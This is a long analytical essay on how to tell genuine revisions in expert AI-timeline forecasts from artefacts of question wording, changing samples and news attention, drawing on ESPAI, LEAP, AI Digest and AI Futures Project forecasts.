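These are different quantities, as the pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, points out. Let p be a panelist's probability of rapid progress, a the share of the panel that they expect to choose "rapid" if it happens, and b the share that they expect to choose it if it doesn't. The share they should predict is

p × a + (1 − p) × b.

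In an example adapted from titotal, a panelist believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance, that 90% of the panel would recognise it, and that 20% would choose "rapid" even if progress were slower. Their answer should be 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.36, or 36%. If they had answered 23% with the same expectations about the panel, their probability of rapid progress would be only about 4%. If they instead expected 70% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happened, and nobody to choose it otherwise, an answer of 23% would mean they gave rapid progress a 33% chance. The answer always matches the panelist's own probability only if they expect the whole panel to get it right.

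Few panelists are likely to have made this calculation. The scenarios took up three and a half pages, with no reminder of the question at the end, and one superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread the question. Some of the answers may therefore be probabilities, and nobody can tell which.

The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the question by arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, so it could score forecasts of the panel's votes but not direct forecasts of progress. It added that each of its main findings rested on several pieces of evidence, and titotal accepts that the problem affects one question out of 18. titotal would have asked directly for the probability of each scenario and added a question about the panel's votes for scoring. This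 seems the better design, because it would show what the experts believe and still let the institute check their accuracy.

Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error, also objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious. It included robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Panelists had no slower option, so the slow scenario would also be the best match for a world with less progress. Calling that much progress "slow" may have influenced what panelists considered normal.

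The 23% figure is thus a forecast of a future vote, not the probability of rapid progress or the share of experts who expect it. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel for timelines for a "rapid AI progress" scenario. Comparing those dates with the 23% would not show how much the panel had revised its forecasts, because the two questions were about different things.

### When a framing effect cancels out

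A framing effect makes the level of a forecast uncertain, but it doesn't necessarily distort the change between surveys. Suppose people really expect a wait of 30 years in one survey and 20 in the next, and the question format adds ten years to every answer. The results will be 40 years and then 30, which is still a ten-year drop. If the format doubles every answer instead, the results will be 60 years and then 40. The drop in years is twice as large as it should be, but the wait is still one-third shorter.

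Wording effects in ESPAI seem closer to multiplying the forecast wait than to adding a fixed number of years. The fixed-years format roughly doubles the wait for HLMI, and asking about occupations (FAOL) instead of tasks (HLMI) made the wait 3.8 times as long in 2022 and 3.9 times as long in 2023. Because that ratio barely changed, the percentage by which the waits shortened between those surveys, about 35% for both milestones, is a more robust measure of the revision than the number of years. The ratio was only 2.7 in 2016, so comparisons with that year depend much more on the choice of question.

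Nothing cancels if the mix of formats changes between waves. The 2023 results can be used to show how large the error could be. Assume that one group has a median wait of 17 years and the other 34, that both expect the same chance of HLMI every year, and that nobody ever changes their mind. If a share w of the respondents gets the fixed-years format, the combined probability that HLMI has not arrived after t years is

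w × 0.5^(t/34) + (1 − w) × 0.5^(t/17).

The combined median is the value of t at which this equals 0.5. With equal groups it is 23.6 years, close to the 24 years Grace and colleagues report. If 80% of respondents get the fixed-years format, the median is 29.4 years, and if only 20% do, it is 19.3. A survey team that moved from 80% to 20% would report that experts now expect HLMI about ten years sooner, even though no one's opinion had changed.

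The mix of formats did not change between 2022 and 2023, because AI Impacts assigned the two formats in equal proportions both times. The 12.5-year shift described in the previous section (95% interval 7.6 to 17.4 years) also comes from comparing only fixed-probabilities answers, so a change of mix cannot have caused it.

Less is known about the fixed-years group, but its forecast probably moved earlier too. Its 2023 median was 34 years, while the 2022 median for both formats combined was 37, and the fixed-years forecasts in 2022 were later than the fixed-probabilities ones. No mix of the 2023 answers could reproduce the 2022 median of 37 years, because any mix gives a median between 17 and 34. The within-format test doesn't show whether different people answered in the two years.

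The danger is greater when comparing different surveys. According to the 2016 paper, the earlier surveys of HLMI timelines used fixed probabilities. Comparing one of them with ESPAI's combined forecast could make experts appear to have moved their dates later when only the format had changed. With the 2023 numbers, this error would be about seven years, the difference between 17 and 24.

### A short list of wording checks

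Before treating a difference between two forecasts as a revision, it is worth checking the following points against the original questionnaires:

- Whether the milestone has the same definition. The 2019 survey, for example, asked its new respondents about "almost all tasks" instead of every task. An earlier survey that the 2016 team consulted required only that a machine could do most professions as well as a typical person.
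- Whether respondents gave years or probabilities and, if the result combines both, whether the proportions stayed the same.
- Which time spans or probabilities the question offered. In the fixed-years format, a date beyond the last time span often comes from the fitted curve and not from anything the respondents wrote.
- Which instructions, examples and other questions came first.
- For very small probabilities, whether people answered in percentages or in odds.
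- Whether the published number is a probability, a date or a predicted share of votes.

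## Checking whether the same people answered

Two waves of a survey can ask the same question in the same words and get different forecasts because different people replied, even if no expert revised their forecast. For AI forecasts, the change could be large because experts disagree widely. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, disagreement between experts accounts for 51% of the total variation in their forecasts, and the uncertainty each expert expressed accounts for the other 49%.

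### How an average can move when nobody changes their mind

Suppose a survey reaches two kinds of researcher. Language researchers expect a milestone in 20 years, and robotics researchers expect it in 60. If each group supplies half of the answers, the average wait is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 60 = 40 years. If the survey is repeated soon afterwards and language researchers supply three-quarters of the answers, the average is 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 60 = 30 years. The forecast has moved ten years earlier even though nobody changed their mind.

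In practice, opinions and group shares usually change together, as in this version of the example:

| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Language researchers' share of answers | 50% | 75% |
| Language researchers' average wait | 20 years | 18 years |
| Robotics researchers' share of answers | 50% | 25% |
| Robotics researchers' average wait | 60 years | 56 years |
| Average wait for everyone | 40 years | 27.5 years |

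The overall average fell by 12.5 years, although neither group shortened its forecast by more than four. Demographers split such changes with a method called the Kitagawa decomposition. To find the effect of changes of opinion, multiply the change in each group's forecast by the group's average share over the two waves, and add the results:

0.625 × (−2) + 0.375 × (−4) = −2.75 years.

To find the effect of the changing shares, multiply the change in each group's share by the group's average forecast, and add again:

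0.25 × 19 + (−0.25) × 58 = −9.75 years.

The two effects add up to the full 12.5 years, and less than a quarter of it reflects a change of opinion.

The method applies only approximately to ESPAI's median years, because they are not averages of waits. It is exact for the height of the combined curve in any year, because that height is the average of the respondents' probabilities. A more serious limitation is that an analyst can only use groups that the survey identifies. LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave similar forecasts, so most of the disagreement is between people in the same profession, and holding the mix of professions constant would do little to control for it.

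### The larger ESPAI sample in 2023

Between 2022 and 2023, ESPAI grew from 738 respondents to 2,778 and from two publication venues to six, while its response rate fell from 17% to 15%. Authors from the two original conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, made up 58% of the 2023 participants, and the rest had published only in the four new venues.

To check whether this mattered, Grace and colleagues compared the 2023 forecasts of authors from the old and new venues. Their dates for a 50% chance of HLMI differed by only a quarter of a year. Since the new authors made up 42% of the sample, adding them moved the HLMI date by about 0.42 × 0.25 = 0.1 years. The new venues therefore explain almost none of the 13-year revision.

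For FAOL, the gap between the two sets of authors was 6.3 years, which gives an effect of about 2.6 years, small next to a revision of 48 years. The gap may be due to chance. The FAOL curve rises so slowly that six years corresponds to about three percentage points of probability. If individual probabilities have a standard deviation of around 40 points, which is plausible when many people answer near 0% or 100%, the difference between two groups of this size has a standard error of about three points.

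Only two of the 36 other milestones in the comparison, telephone banking and playing all Atari games, differed by more than a year. The similarity is unsurprising because the two research communities overlap. At least 529 of the people who opened the 2023 survey had published in both an old venue and a new one.

Where respondents were educated makes more difference. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, and Grace's team found a gap in the same direction in 2016 and 2022. But a ten-percentage-point rise in their share of the sample would bring the average forecast forward by only 0.10 × 11 = 1.1 years. Even raising their share from zero to 100% would bring it forward by 11 years, still less than the revision.

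Their share was probably fairly stable anyway. In 2023, they made up 39% of the respondents whose forecasts the team compared by region. The figure was 38% in the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, which covered the two original conferences.

Respondents were also more likely to finish the survey in 2023 (95%) than in 2022 (73%). This could have distorted the comparison if impatient people had left before reaching the timing questions. However, the share of all respondents who gave a usable answer was similar in both years, at about 62% for HLMI and 27% or 28% for FAOL. Most of the additional dropouts in 2022 therefore probably left after answering these questions.

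### Who did not reply to ESPAI

About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part. To see how they differed from those who did, Grace and colleagues looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Industry staff were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average invitee, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

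If the shortfall in Asia applies equally to people who took their first degree there, they would have made up about 46% of respondents with full participation, instead of 39%. The HLMI forecast would then have been about 0.8 years earlier. Most of the other characteristics had no statistically significant association with HLMI forecasts, so correcting for them would probably change little. But some of these comparisons had too few people to reliably detect smaller differences. For example, when the team split respondents by how long they had worked in their field, each of the four groups had between 36 and 65 people.

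The missing industry staff are a concern even if industry and academia give similar forecasts on average. "Industry" includes people who apply AI in other businesses as well as people at the leading AI companies, who can see unreleased systems, so the survey may be missing some of the best-informed people.

The team also tried to keep people's opinions from affecting whether they took part. The invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress, although they linked to earlier ESPAI surveys. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had previously thought a great deal about when HLMI would arrive, so enthusiasts did not dominate the sample. The $50 reward probably helped, since a pilot group offered money replied at a substantially higher rate than one offered none.

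People who reply may still differ in opinion from people who don't. If that difference is the same in every wave, it mostly cancels out when the waves are compared. A rough calculation shows how much it would have to change between 2022 and 2023 to explain the revision.

The 2022 respondents gave HLMI roughly a 35% chance of arriving by 2047, and the 2023 respondents gave it 50%. Suppose nobody changed their mind, and every researcher was either an optimist who put this chance at 80% or a sceptic who put it at 20%. Optimists would then have to grow from a quarter of the respondents to half. If the two groups were equally common among the people invited, the optimists' response rate would have had to rise from 8.5% to 15% while the sceptics' fell from 25.5% to 15%.

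Such a large swing in 14 months is hard to believe, but a smaller one is quite possible. The release of ChatGPT may have made optimists more eager to answer a survey about the future of AI. If their share of respondents had risen from 25% to 30%, this would account for three of the 15 percentage points.

The pool of researchers also changes, because each ESPAI wave surveys people who published in the previous year. Newcomers with different views could change the field's average opinion without anyone changing their mind. That would be a real change in what AI researchers think, but it would not show that experienced researchers had revised their forecasts because of something they learned.

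### The 2019 matched panel

Asking the same people again is the direct way to find out whether they changed their minds. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2019 by contacting all 352 respondents to the 2016 survey. Of these, 84 replied, and the team could match 49 usable HLMI forecasts to the same person's earlier answer. In 2016, this group's combined forecast was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2062. Just over three years later, the 50% date had moved to 2076.

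Over the same period, the forecast from fresh samples barely moved, from 2058 to 2060. The 2016 respondents may have become more sceptical while newer authors were more optimistic, so that the two changes nearly cancelled out. The difference may also come from the wording, since the matched group got the original HLMI definition and the fresh sample got the easier one. The 14-year shift may also be mostly noise. It was not statistically significant in the team's main tests, which compared the group's combined curves.

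This is unsurprising for a group this small. Some forecasts run to centuries, so individual revisions could realistically have a standard deviation of 50 years. The average revision of 49 people would then have a standard error of about seven years (50 / √49) and a 95% margin of error of about 14 years either way. Reducing that margin to five years would take about 380 people.

Splitting the group by question format doesn't settle whether it became more sceptical. The change had a p-value of 0.03 among people who gave probabilities for fixed years, but 0.86 among those who gave years for fixed probabilities. A single p-value of 0.03 from two tests is weak evidence, and if the whole group had become more sceptical, the change should appear in both formats.

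The group's median wait rose from about 46 years to 57. If people had repeated the wait they gave in 2016, their predicted dates would have been only about three years later.

The panel also shows how dropout can distort a comparison. Calculated the same way, the 2016 forecast was 2058 for all respondents, four years earlier than for the 49 who later answered again. Comparing the full 2016 sample with the 2019 panel would therefore show a shift of 18 years, four of them due to who dropped out. Researchers with a first degree in Asia, who tend to give earlier dates, were 14% of those who replied in 2019 and 29% of those who didn't. This may explain some of the four-year gap, although region no longer significantly predicted who replied once the team controlled for other characteristics.

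### LEAP's repeated question

LEAP's first matched comparison is larger and more recent. Panelists forecast AI's effect on society by 2040 in the summer of 2025 and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026. They used the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised and which has ten levels. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Agriculture is at level 9 and the rise of humans is at level 10.

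Each panelist divided 100% among the levels. Multiplying each level by its probability and adding the results gives that person's expected level. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these averages for people who answered both times:

| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

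Moving 20 percentage points of probability up one level raises a person's expected level by 0.20. The experts' revision was therefore modest, and the superforecasters' was about twice as large. New respondents cannot have caused either change.

If the survey had drawn a new sample each time, a change in who answered could easily have hidden a revision of this size. In spring 2026, the experts' average was 0.81 levels above the public's. If members of the public had replaced a quarter of the experts in the second sample, its average would have been about 0.20 lower, and the survey would have shown no change.

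Some individual answers also changed more than the averages did. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters, 74% ended within one level of their first answer, 15% (about 40 people) moved up by more than one level, and 11% (about 29) moved down by more than one. If each of these 69 people had moved by 1.5 levels, their changes would have mostly cancelled out, raising the group's average by only 0.06. Most of the overall rise would then have come from smaller changes among the other 195 people.

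A small average revision can therefore mean that most people hardly changed their minds, or that many changed them in opposite directions. The distribution of individual changes distinguishes these cases, but it doesn't show why people changed their answers. Some of the 69 large changes may reflect new evidence, while others may come from panelists who had no firm view and would have answered differently a week later. Repeating the question after a few weeks, before much had happened in AI, would give an estimate of how much answers vary without new evidence.

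The choice of summary also affects how large the change looks here. The share of matched experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%, which looks larger than a change of 0.20 levels. An expert who moves from 36% for level 7 and 34% for level 8 to 34% and 36% changes their most likely outcome but barely changes their forecast.

This appears to be the only LEAP question with a published matched comparison so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (September 2026) cites a ninth wave, on catastrophic risk, in which experts gave a 0.3% chance that AI would be involved in a catastrophe by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. These forecasts could serve as a baseline if LEAP repeats the questions, but they do not yet show whether experts have revised their estimates.

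### Weaknesses of panels and open platforms

A panel needs far fewer people than a series of fresh samples to measure a change with the same precision, because lasting differences between people cancel out. If n people answer in each wave, σ is the standard deviation of their answers and ρ is the correlation between a person's two answers, the variance of the average change is

2σ²(1 − ρ) / n.

With fresh samples, ρ is zero. If ρ is 0.8 in a panel, surveying the same 100 people twice measures the change as precisely as surveying two fresh samples of 500 people each.

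This advantage shrinks as people leave. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 335 people, 277 of them experts and 58 superforecasters. Both the first and eighth waves were completed by 264 people, about a fifth fewer. That is good retention for such a demanding survey, but the people who stayed may be more interested in AI than those who left, or may have reacted differently to recent progress. Comparing the two groups' first answers would reveal some of these differences, but not how the opinions of those who left changed afterwards.

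Practice is another problem. LEAP asks its panelists to forecast every month and explain their reasoning, so after nine months they have probably thought about AI forecasts much more than colleagues in similar jobs. This may improve their forecasts, but it also makes them less typical of experts in general. Panelists may also remember their earlier answers and stay close to them to seem consistent. A panel that never recruits new members gradually becomes less representative of a field in which many researchers are newcomers.

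Open platforms have the opposite problem, because their forecasters change all the time. On Metaculus, anyone can join a question after reading about a new AI model, and people who lose interest can stop updating. If newcomers expect AGI sooner than existing forecasters, the median moves earlier even if nobody revises a forecast. Some of the large swings in the Metaculus median between 2020 and 2022 could have come from changes in who was forecasting.

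Some of the newcomers to Metaculus are AI agents. In August 2026, they held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition on the site, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). This does not show how many agents forecast the date of AGI, but anyone who treats a Metaculus median as a measure of human opinion now needs to check whether AI agents contributed to it.

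### What a survey should publish

AI Impacts already publishes its questionnaires and anonymised answers. The most useful addition would be an anonymous code for each respondent that stays the same from survey to survey. Many researchers have taken more than one ESPAI survey, and the team emails each invitee a private link. If it has kept a secure record of which address belongs to which answers, it could still publish a comparison of the people who answered in both 2022 and 2023. Even 200 such people would be four times as many as in the 2019 panel.

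For people who took part only once, a survey should publish each group's forecast and its share of the invitations and of the answers in every wave. Readers could then recalculate the new forecast using the old shares. The survey should group people by region, employer type, seniority and publication venue, with the leading AI companies separate from the rest of industry. It would also help to report how forecasts differ between people who replied at once and people who needed several reminders, since late repliers may resemble those who never reply.

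Panels should publish the earlier forecasts of people who dropped out, along with the full distribution of individual changes. Open platforms could publish a second median that includes only people who updated their forecasts shortly before both of the dates being compared.

A new survey could also combine the two designs by inviting everyone from the previous wave along with a fresh random sample. The returning respondents' answers would show how much they had changed their minds. Comparing them with first-time respondents would help show whether dropout, practice or new arrivals in the field had affected the result.

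## Tracing revisions to AI releases and other news

Between the ESPAI waves of summer 2022 and October 2023, OpenAI released ChatGPT, on 30 November 2022, and a more capable model, GPT-4, the following March. Later that March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

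Any of these events could have helped move the HLMI forecast from 2060 to 2047, but two survey waves are not enough to tell which did, because all the events happened between them and each question gives only one difference. The results would look the same whether GPT-4 caused ten years of the revision and the open letters three, or the reverse.

Comparing the survey waves also can't separate the effect of new capabilities from the effect of publicity. The model behind ChatGPT was a refinement of models OpenAI had already made available to developers, so researchers who followed language models closely had little to learn from it. But many ESPAI respondents work in other areas of AI, and publicity may have led some of them to look for the first time at real evidence of what language models could do.

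A survey that stays open through an important event gives a better test, because the organisers can compare answers from just before and just after it.

### Forecasts before and after o3

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey in which the website AI Digest collected forecasts from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Most questions concerned the best score any AI system would achieve on a particular benchmark by the end of 2025. On 20 December, about three weeks after the survey opened, OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before answering.

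The clearest change was on FrontierMath, a set of problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. o3 scored about 24%, up from a previous best of 2%. That was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before o3's result, with a year still to go.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast before o3 was about 30% below the final score of 40.7%, and the median after o3 was about 10% too high. Taken as percentage points, these errors mean the median forecast rose from roughly 11% to roughly 51%.

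About 13 points of this 40-point increase were unavoidable, because the best score to date can't fall and anyone who accepted OpenAI's result had to forecast at least 24%. The other 27 points are the further rise that the median respondent expected over the next 12 months. Before o3, the median respondent had expected a rise of about 9 points in 13 months. Respondents seem to have treated o3 as evidence of faster progress as well as a higher starting point.

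Binksmith and colleagues report that forecasts were generally higher after the announcement. This was true even for RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems on which the best known score had barely changed. Raising those forecasts was reasonable because, as Epoch AI notes, scores on the survey's benchmarks tend to rise together.

The main limitation is that different people answered before and after o3. AI Digest recruited respondents through Twitter, its mailing list and personal networks, and several well-known forecasters shared their own answers, which may have brought in their followers. People who expected HLMI before 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts. If excitement about o3 attracted more of these people, that alone would have raised the median. The respondents were also unusual in that half of them expected HLMI by 2030, so their reaction is weak evidence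 of how ESPAI's respondents would have reacted.

The organisers also updated the benchmark scores shown in the survey several weeks after it opened. For SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software problems, some respondents saw a best score of 55% and others saw o3's 72%. Some of the change in forecasts could therefore come from the score respondents were shown, whether or not they had followed the news.

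Differences between the early and later respondents do not cast doubt on the FrontierMath result, because most of the early forecasts had become impossible, but they matter more for the other benchmarks. One check would be to look at questions that had little to do with o3, such as how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem. If later respondents gave higher answers there too, a change in who answered would be a likelier explanation. A better test would have been to ask the early respondents again after the announcement.

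### The AI Futures Project's revisions

We can follow the forecasts of the same few people at the AI Futures Project over a longer period, along with the reasons they gave. In April 2025 the project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved from 2027 to 2028 while he and his coauthors were writing it.

The group's published dates moved later again in December 2025, then earlier in three updates during 2026. These updates use several milestones, which the table lists separately.

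| Date | Milestone | Revision | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding, as predicted by the group's model | 3–5 years later than in the previous model | AI will speed up research less before coding is fully automated |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo: late 2029 to mid 2028; Lifland: early 2032 to mid 2030 | Faster growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete |
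| August 2026 | Automated Coder, if progress is as fast as technically feasible | Slightly earlier | New methods based on coding speed and revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Kokotajlo: from 50% before 2029 to likely in 2027, a view all the authors shared | Evidence of faster progress at Anthropic |

The December revision came largely from a change of method. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the model behind *AI 2027* and assumed that AI able to automate only part of the research would speed it up less. The 3–5 years is the difference between the two models' forecasts, and the forecasters' own opinions may have moved less. For example, the old model predicted a superhuman coder, a slightly harder milestone than an Automated Coder, by December 2028, but Eli Lifland had already adjusted for possible errors in that model, and his median was 2030.

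In April, the authors relied mainly on time horizons, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length, in human working time, of the software tasks it completes at a stated success rate. Kokotajlo and colleagues had previously estimated that time horizons were doubling every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo now put the doubling time at 4 months and Lifland at 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

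A simplified calculation shows how much each change matters. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so going from a one-hour time horizon to a three-year one takes log₂(6,000) ≈ 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the old rate and 50 at Kokotajlo's new one. Lowering the requirement to one year leaves about 11 doublings, which take 44 months at the new rate. The faster trend therefore shortens the forecast by 19 months, and the lower requirement shortens it by another 6. The group's actual model has more parts and gave a smaller total revision of about 18 months, but the example suggests that most of the change came from the measured trend and less from Kokotajlo's impression of one model.

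The trend reflected METR's revised measurements as well as news about AI. The new version showed faster growth than the old one. The authors also mentioned rising revenue from coding agents and the confidence of some researchers at AI companies, though they gave the researchers' opinions little weight.

The August update added a method based on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was then 2 and thought an Automated Coder would correspond to about 20. The simplest version assumes that the uplift minus one doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 would take 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive around May 2028. This was close to Kokotajlo's April forecast of mid 2028, and he became more confident because methods based on time horizons and revenue gave similar results.

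The present uplift is hard to measure, however. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an internal survey, while Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value. If the true figure were 1.5, the forecast would move five months later. The group also decided in August that its forecasts would assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. Only some members had already been assuming this, so a small difference between the April and August dates may partly reflect the new assumption.

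### METR's report on Anthropic

The group's biggest surprise came on 5 November 2026 with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Its main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

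Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was therefore speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Attributing 80% of a doubling to AI on a multiplicative scale gives this figure, since 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November.

The November forecast was that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. This milestone is roughly the point when a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, so his median moved earlier by at least a year. Comparing the November forecast with April's mid-2028 date for an Automated Coder would make the revision look smaller than it was,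 because automating research is harder than automating coding.

The new forecast was based on more than one calculation. Extending recent progress in a straight line gave the second half of 2027, and extending employees' own estimates of their speed-up gave mid 2028. When the authors kept only the runs of their model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median was February 2027. But these methods share much of their evidence, and several use data from Anthropic, so they don't independently confirm the forecast. The authors also warned that they had published quickly and might have made errors.

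The METR estimate is very uncertain. According to Lorica, it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Applying the same 80% share to 1.4 gives a speed-up from AI of only 1.4^0.8 ≈ 1.3, which would be a much weaker reason to expect automated research in 2027.

Outsiders can't easily tell which figure is better. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence "had multiple plausible interpretations". Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. This independence makes METR's report more credible than a company's own announcement, but readers still have to trust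 METR's interpretation of data they cannot see.

Earlier in the year, there had also been a false alarm when Anthropic's Mythos model seemed to achieve six months of progress in three on the company's index of model capabilities. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) notes that progress returned to about its earlier rate over the next two months. Wiblin suspects that the jump came from training a much larger model, and expects similar jumps every year or two as companies train still larger ones. METR's later estimate draws on more evidence than one jump, but the episode shows that an apparent acceleration can disappear within months.

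### Other forecasters from 2023 to 2026

Forecasters outside AI Futures also changed direction. A comparison published in April 2026 covered people who had given at least two dated forecasts for AGI, with some indication of their uncertainty. In 2023 and 2024, most of them moved their forecasts earlier. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, the forecaster Peter Wildeford, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the Metaculus community moved theirs later, and only the writer Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026, including the comparison's author, moved their forecast earlier.

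According to the comparison, the forecasters used different definitions of AGI, and some changed their own definition between forecasts. The comparison treated a "superhuman coder" and the automation of 99% of remote work as similar enough to include. It also rounded the forecasts to four dates and estimated some of the uncertainty ranges. The directions of the revisions are therefore more reliable than their sizes.

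The agreement in early 2026 is also weaker evidence than it seems. People who reconsidered their forecasts and left them unchanged may not have published anything, so a count based on published forecasts would miss them. The forecasters also read the same reports and often each other's work. If five of them revise their forecasts after seeing the same graph, their revisions reflect only one piece of evidence about AI.

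Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, offers an explanation for the reversals. In 2025, reasoning models seemed to be improving less broadly than people had hoped, AI agents were unreliable, and the public saw GPT-5 as a flop. Then Claude Opus 4.5 came out, and programmers found they could leave it to do substantial projects. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called agents "slop" in October 2025 and expected them to need another decade, but within two months he was calling them a powerful "alien tool".

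Measured progress had not changed direction in the same way. Wiblin reports that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from about 40 benchmarks, had been rising two to three times faster since September 2024 than in the previous two years. GPT-5 was in line with that trend. This supports his view that moods about AI move "somewhat independently of the underlying technical reality".

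The forecasters who lengthened their timelines in 2025 may have been responding to evidence that models with high benchmark scores were less useful in practice than they had expected. If so, Opus 4.5 was a good reason to shorten their timelines again, because people could use it for work that earlier models had failed to do.

The same news can justify a revision for one forecaster and not another, depending on what each already expected. In July 2026, Wiblin reviewed the year's evidence item by item and moved his forecast about one year earlier. His reasons included the early arrival of useful agents, rapidly growing revenue and signs that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. He did not count the doubling of time horizons every four months, because he already expected it. Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected slower growth, so they did revise their forecasts because of it.

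Wiblin also considered evidence for a longer wait. An AI system managing a café in Stockholm had hired staff and dealt with local officials, but its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. He thought AI's progress at this kind of messy, open-ended work could lag far behind its progress at coding.

More people brought their forecasts forward that autumn. In October, Todd wrote in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that his March 2025 predictions had been too slow. Four days after the METR report, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the report had "updated many towards shorter timelines". RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. On 19 November, Croxton reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026) that experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive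 as soon as the following year.

Others have expected a much longer wait. Epoch AI cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued for timelines of several decades. Someone with this view may expect fast progress on benchmarks but think they are a poor guide to whether AI can do whole jobs. A higher score would then give them little reason to revise their forecast.

Wiblin still saw a real chance in July that the transition would last until the mid-2030s. One reason was that a company might automate all its researchers but lack the computing power to run their experiments. METR's report found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating over the next year, but it doesn't rule out such a shortage later.

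### Signs of a response to evidence

Nobody can directly observe why a forecaster changed their mind, but a few signs suggest that the forecaster was more likely responding to evidence than to public attention to AI.

It helps if the forecaster said in advance what would change their mind, because people can't then invent a reason after the mood has changed. In spring 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that he would wait until the summer to see whether the growth in time horizons was speeding up, and would shorten his timelines if it was. He followed this rule in his April 2026 revision, although much later than he had planned. Wiblin said in July 2026 that faster progress in Anthropic's next release would be "a big deal", and that he would make a large revision if an AI-run shop began competing successfully with human managers.

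The revision should also be largest for the milestones that the evidence bears on. A model that solves hard mathematics problems should change forecasts for mathematics more than forecasts for folding laundry. If every date moves by a similar proportion, the forecaster may simply feel more optimistic about AI. Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is an exception, because it could reasonably bring almost every milestone forward. The forecaster should then be able to explain how faster research would lead to those milestones.

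Finally, a forecast change based on evidence should last after the news coverage fades. If forecasts drift back without any new reason, attention probably caused much of the original change. But anyone who moved their forecast earlier because progress seemed to speed up with Mythos had good reason to move it back when progress slowed again.

The forecast changes in the 2023 ESPAI survey are partly consistent with respondents reacting to evidence. The forecast for writing a bestselling novel moved clearly earlier and the one for truck drivers did not move, as one would expect if respondents had learned mainly about language models.

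However, forecasts for most narrow tasks moved far less than the forecast for HLMI, which also includes physical tasks. Respondents also expected AI researchers to be automated much sooner, so they may have reasoned that AI would speed up its own development. They may equally have become more optimistic about AI in general, which would affect forecasts for broad and distant milestones most. ESPAI did not record what respondents thought would change their minds, so its data cannot distinguish these explanations.

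It is also too early to tell whether the change lasted, because AI Impacts has not published a later survey. The Metaculus forecasts are weak evidence that it did. Their median date for general AI was still earlier in February 2026 than in 2023, but Metaculus has different forecasters and asks a different question from AI Impacts.

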